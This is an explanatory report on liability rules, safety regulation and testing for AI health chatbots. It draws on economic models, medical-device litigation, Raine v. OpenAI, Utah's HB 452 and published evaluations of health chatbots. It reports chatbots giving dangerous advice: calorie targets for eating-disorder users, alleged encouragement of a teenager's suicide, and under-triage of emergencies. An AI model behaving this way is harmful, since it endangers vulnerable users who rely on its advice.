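The better rule depends on how good the technology already is. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative example, holding the professional liable works better when *p* is between about 14% and 65%, because the tool is useful but makes enough mistakes to need checking. Above 65% (correct advice about 83% of the time), holding the vendor liable works better, because a further gain in accuracy is worth more than the checking. The exact figures mean little outside the example, but they suggest that the case for holding the professional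 liable weakens as AI tools improve.

The only advantage of professional liability in this model is that it makes somebody check the advice. Where checking is not worthwhile, vendor liability is always at least as good. Nobody at NEDA read Tessa's answers before visitors did, and no charity could do so for 10,000 conversations a year. On this reasoning, the vendor should bear most of the liability for an unattended chatbot, while the argument for holding a clinic liable is stronger when its doctors review each answer. The model leaves out a kind of check that suits a charity, in which staff occasionally test the tool with questions and report what they find.

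Careful users can also make a vendor less careful. If the professional catches 80% of hallucinations, the vendor expects to pay for only a fifth as many, so it saves only a fifth as much by improving the tool. Hospitals with excellent radiologists could therefore end up with less accurate software, unless their contracts specify how accurate it must be.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making professionals liable only if they failed to check. This resembles the combined rule for the vendor and charities, but here it leads professionals to check too much, because checking protects them from liability as well as the patient from harm. Once the tool is good enough that professionals stop checking, they become liable again and the vendor no longer has a reason to improve it. Under this rule, a court must also establish whether the professional checked, and sometimes what the check found.

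The model assumes that both parties can pay damages in full. If the vendor could not, holding it liable would lose much of its advantage, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that regulation before release might be necessary.

### Weak requirements for the downstream company

A similar problem arises further up the supply chain, between the developer of an AI model and the integrator that builds on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies regulation instead of liability, but the incentives are closely related. In the paper's economic model, a developer brings a general-purpose AI model to some level of safety, and an integrator then adapts it and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each pays a cost that increases with the square of the safety it adds.

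Suppose the developer and integrator share revenue equally and have the same costs, with revenue and costs scaled to keep the numbers simple. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product reaches 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the integrator's product to reach 0.49. The developer adds nothing, because the integrator must reach 0.49 even without help. The integrator adds all 0.49 itself, because it still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the integrator's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

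Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so in the worst case the product becomes a quarter less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak requirement will backfire, however they divide it. The effect is larger when the developer's share is bigger.

Setting requirements for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the integrator would have gained by doing less than it had promised. The requirement makes the promise credible, which may explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

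Liability rules could have the same weakness. If courts expected integrators to run a cursory test and expected nothing of developers, a developer could leave more of the safety work to its customers, much as the vendor under the fixed 50/50 split releases an untested tool because it knows the charities will check. Contracts between developers and integrators may add to the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a qualified person to be involved in certain health uses, which leaves that part of the work to the integrator or the clinic. These clauses are sensible because the developer cannot review each patient's answer, but they are no reason for a court to excuse the developer from testing its own model.

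The result depends on buyers being able to recognize safety, because in the model safer products earn more revenue. Small charities often cannot do this. When buyers cannot recognize safety, neither company has much reason to add it, and even a weak requirement would probably help. A weak requirement is therefore more likely to backfire when the buyer is a hospital with its own specialists than when it is a charity that cannot compare chatbots.

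## What is known about liability and testing in practice

Economic models of testing assume that companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, but nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes AI companies test more. The closest evidence comes from medical devices and hospitals, where researchers can compare decades of lawsuits, patents and injuries.

### Jaw implants and the companies that supplied the plastic

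In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. Each one contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 suits against it, involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

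The component-supplier rule favored DuPont throughout, but the company still had to litigate for years to benefit from it. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid suits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer could pay them.

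Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new products using 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, which they sorted into narrow technical categories. They counted a category as implant-related if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors, and compared how patenting changed after 1990 in implant categories and in other medical devices. If the difference between the two groups had stayed the same, an implant category would have averaged 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual average was 0.56 lower, a fall of 36%.

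The evidence fits a shortage of materials better than a loss of patient confidence in implants or implant makers' fear of being sued. Foreign companies sold to the same American patients but could buy more easily from suppliers outside the United States, and their implant patenting held up much better. Implant operations did not drop significantly relative to other procedures. Polymer patenting did not fall either, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

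The study measures invention, so it cannot show whether the implants that were never invented would have been safe. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost value at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not fully include the benefit of fewer faulty devices.

### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

The US Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. In the act's findings, Congress acknowledged that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable and that suppliers were leaving the market anyway, partly because of the cost of the suits.

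Under the act, a company that supplies raw materials or parts for an implant is liable to the patient only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications. The supplier can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start, and the patient generally cannot demand the supplier's documents while the judge decides. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well.

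The act also lets a court bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. The patient can request this within 90 days of a final judgment against the manufacturer if the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm and the other defendants probably cannot pay in full. This option is limited because the patient has to show these things from the record of a trial in which the supplier took little part.

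US implant patenting began to recover soon after 1998 and caught up with patenting of other devices within about five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where liability could also lead suppliers to withdraw from a market. The conditions they describe are a large supplier with many other markets, small customers that may go bankrupt, and harms that are hard to predict or insure. These conditions hold when a small integrator builds a health chatbot on a large developer's model. If the integrator pays the developer $3,000 a year and a single relapse costs $1,000,000, the developer may decide that health customers are not worth the risk. Google's old terms for Gemini, which banned medical advice,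 were a mild form of withdrawal.

The parallel with DuPont is weaker on precautions, because DuPont could do little to make Vitek's implant safer, whereas how a developer trains its model affects whether a chatbot will recommend a calorie deficit to someone with anorexia. A developer that hosts its model can also monitor misuse and fix a fault for many customers at once. Shielding developers from suits would therefore remove an incentive to take precautions that matters more than DuPont's did.

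The act also relied on federal law, which required implant makers to show that their devices were safe and effective. Many advice chatbots are released to the public without such a review. The act made an exception for faulty materials, such as a polymer that fails to meet its specifications. If Congress copied the act for AI, that exception might never apply, because the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise accurate output.

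Integrators also have more alternatives than implant makers did. An implant maker that lost its polymer faced a costly search for a replacement, but an integrator can switch to another developer or to an open-weight model, though the replacement may have weaker safeguards. On balance, the implant study is a good reason to give developers a quick way out of lawsuits when they only sold access to a sound model, but a poor reason to protect a developer that helped design the tool.

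### Whether legal pressure makes products and care safer

Fewer patents could mean fewer dangerous products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied safety directly, following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and applications recovered once the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

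This gives some support to the view that liability improves products, but these were large companies that could survive seven years in court. A small chatbot vendor might close before it could build a safer version.

Evidence from hospitals bears on whether the content of the legal standard matters. Some American states used to judge doctors by local customs and later moved to a national standard. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital discharge records to compare the quality of treatment as state laws changed. They found signs that quality improved where the new standard expected more of doctors, but no detectable decline where it expected less or where states capped damages for pain and suffering.

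*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common in five states after they introduced caps on damages in the 2000s. But a review of 37 studies, discussed in the JAMA editorial *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), found no association between greater liability and better care.

One plausible reason for the mixed results is that insurance pays most malpractice awards and many injured patients never sue, so changes in the size of awards barely affect doctors. Doctors can more easily act on a change in what the law requires of them. If the same is true for AI, a ruling on what testing a careful vendor does could change behavior more than a few large verdicts.

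### Raine v. OpenAI

A pending case may produce such a ruling. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

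The complaint says that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. It also criticizes the tests, which used single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on one measure of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but the complaint says the score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer exchanges. Those were closer to how Adam used ChatGPT, since he had been talking to it for months.

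OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The testing allegations matter most to the negligence claim, because a design can be defective even if the company tested it carefully. To win on negligence, the Raines would have to show that a careful company would have tested for longer, or on longer conversations, and that such testing would have led it to change the product.

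The case is still at an early stage, and no trial appears to have taken place. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated it with the other California suits in early 2026 and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination is meant partly to handle shared discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's documents, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). An internal test report that one family obtains could therefore help all of them. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

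### Test reports as evidence

In American courts, a claimant can usually demand any relevant document the defendant holds, including test reports, lists of known faults and emails about whether to delay a release. A company can withhold confidential legal advice and material it prepared for a lawsuit, but it can't withhold routine test results just because it sent the report to a lawyer.

*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) shows the risk of selling a product without fixing a defect found in testing. Ford's crash tests had revealed that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in rear collisions at moderate speeds, and Ford sold the car without making inexpensive fixes. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The judge reduced them to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that sum.

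If Cass had tested the upgraded Tessa, found calorie targets in 12 of 200 conversations and released it anyway, the visitor's lawyer could show the jury the report and ask for punitive damages because Cass knew of the danger. If Cass had never tested the upgrade, the lawyer would have to prove that a careful vendor would have tested it and what it would have found. The visitor might still win, but punitive damages would be much less likely. A vendor that finds a danger and does nothing can therefore be worse off than one that never tested. The same is true of a charity that collects complaints and ignores them.

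The safest course is to test and then fix any problems found. OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output helped it defeat the defamation claim in *Walters*. Repairs made after an injury still carry some legal risk, though less. Federal courts do not let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but some states allow it in certain cases. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. But a vendor could repair a chatbot in a day, so waiting for a lawsuit to end would be indefensible.

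Companies may also prefer to keep incidents private. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept injury reports for 100 types of medical device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo compared these with published reports and found that public information about injuries substantially affects the likelihood of litigation.

A 2005 US law generally prevents claimants from obtaining reports that a healthcare provider prepares for a certified patient safety organization, so staff can record mistakes without creating evidence for a lawsuit. A clinic could report its chatbot's errors this way, but a charity that provides no healthcare and most software vendors probably could not.

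### Utah's HB 452 and other safe harbors

Another approach is to reward companies that test. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) took effect on May 7, 2025, and covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe they can. It exempts chatbots that give only scripted answers, so it would not have covered the original Tessa.

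To earn the defense, a supplier must write a policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division and follow it. The policy has to explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harmful conversations and how the supplier responds to an immediate risk of harm. It must also describe the testing done before release and regularly afterward to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional. The supplier must also keep records of the underlying model, its training data and ongoing safety work.

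The defense applies only when someone accuses the supplier of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, which covers practicing without a license. An injured user could still sue for negligence or a defective product, and the filed policy might help her because it records what the supplier promised to do.

Other proposals protect companies from different claims:

| Measure | How a company earns protection | What it protects against |
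|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Files a safety policy, keeps records and follows the policy | State licensing claims |
| Texas HB 149 (in force since January 2026) | Finds its own violation, for example through adversarial testing | The attorney general's claims under the same act |
| RISE Act (a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025) | Publishes documentation of its model and is not reckless | Civil suits over errors when a professional used the tool |

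The Texas law most directly addresses the problem of incriminating test results, because it protects a company that looks for faults and finds one. The RISE Act would do the most to block injured people's claims, but publishing a description of a model does not show that it is safe in a particular clinic.

The main objection to such defenses is that paperwork may replace testing. Utah's act sets the goal that a chatbot pose "no greater risk" than a therapist, but it does not say how many conversations to test, with which users or what failure rate is acceptable. A supplier could file a policy that requires 500 test conversations and follow it exactly. If its chatbot gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, the test would still find none about 61% of the time. No one has a good figure for how often therapists harm their patients either, so it is difficult to check whether a chatbot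 meets the goal.

Supporters can fairly reply that the supplier must prove it did what its policy says, which is more than most vendors now have to prove. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval can block state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Galasso and Luo later found that suits over those devices fell. But the FDA had examined evidence about each device, whereas Utah's division only receives a policy. This suggests that a better defense would require suppliers to file their test results for each major version, including the number of failures and the kinds of people in the test.

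### What tests of health chatbots find and miss

Vendors' own tests can find serious faults, but mainly the kinds they look for. In October 2025, two months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published results from new tests on difficult mental health conversations. The original GPT-5 had responded as OpenAI wanted in 77% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an updated version did so in 91%. In conversations involving psychosis or mania, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. The weakest result was in an area that OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had left out, and the company then added mental health emergencies other than suicide to those tests.

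Those scores also depend on who decides what counts as a good answer. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a charity could reasonably ask for the rating instructions as well as the score.

Outside testers have found failures in products already on the market. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient scenarios and varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, producing 960 answers. The service recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of true emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it told someone with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. Its suicide-crisis message appeared unreliably,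 and less often when the patient described a specific method.

Testing an AI model on written scenarios misses problems that arise when ordinary people use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial with 1,298 British adults, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read about a medical situation and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the people without them. Those using the models left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored good suggestions.

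Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, an inexpensive method that vendors like, and found that the simulations did not predict the failures of real people. The three models they tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But better scores on written scenarios would not show that they do, so vendors need to test with people.

A deployer's visitors may also differ from the people in the vendor's tests. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. The group has an interest in alarming results and designed its prompts to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to the average user. It also used the interface that integrators use, which lacks some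 of the ChatGPT app's safeguards. This makes the results more relevant to a charity's licensed chatbot, because a developer's tests of its own app may reveal little about the tool an integrator builds.

A simple calculation shows how much the population matters. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous diet advice in 5% of conversations with people who have an eating disorder, and in 0.05% of conversations with everyone else. If 1% of the vendor's test users have an eating disorder, the overall failure rate is:

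0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

That is one conversation in 1,000. If 60% of the visitors to an eating-disorder charity's website have the illness, the rate there is:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 0.05% ≈ 3%

The same chatbot is about 30 times as dangerous on the charity's website, although the vendor's figure is accurate for the people it tested.

A chatbot's test participants may differ from the people who later use it. Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot, had a version of this problem even before anyone added generative AI, because its trial left out people who were already ill. A charity can get some idea of the difference by asking the vendor who its test participants were. The charity's own specialists should question the chatbot over several messages, since it can fail on the tenth after passing on the first.
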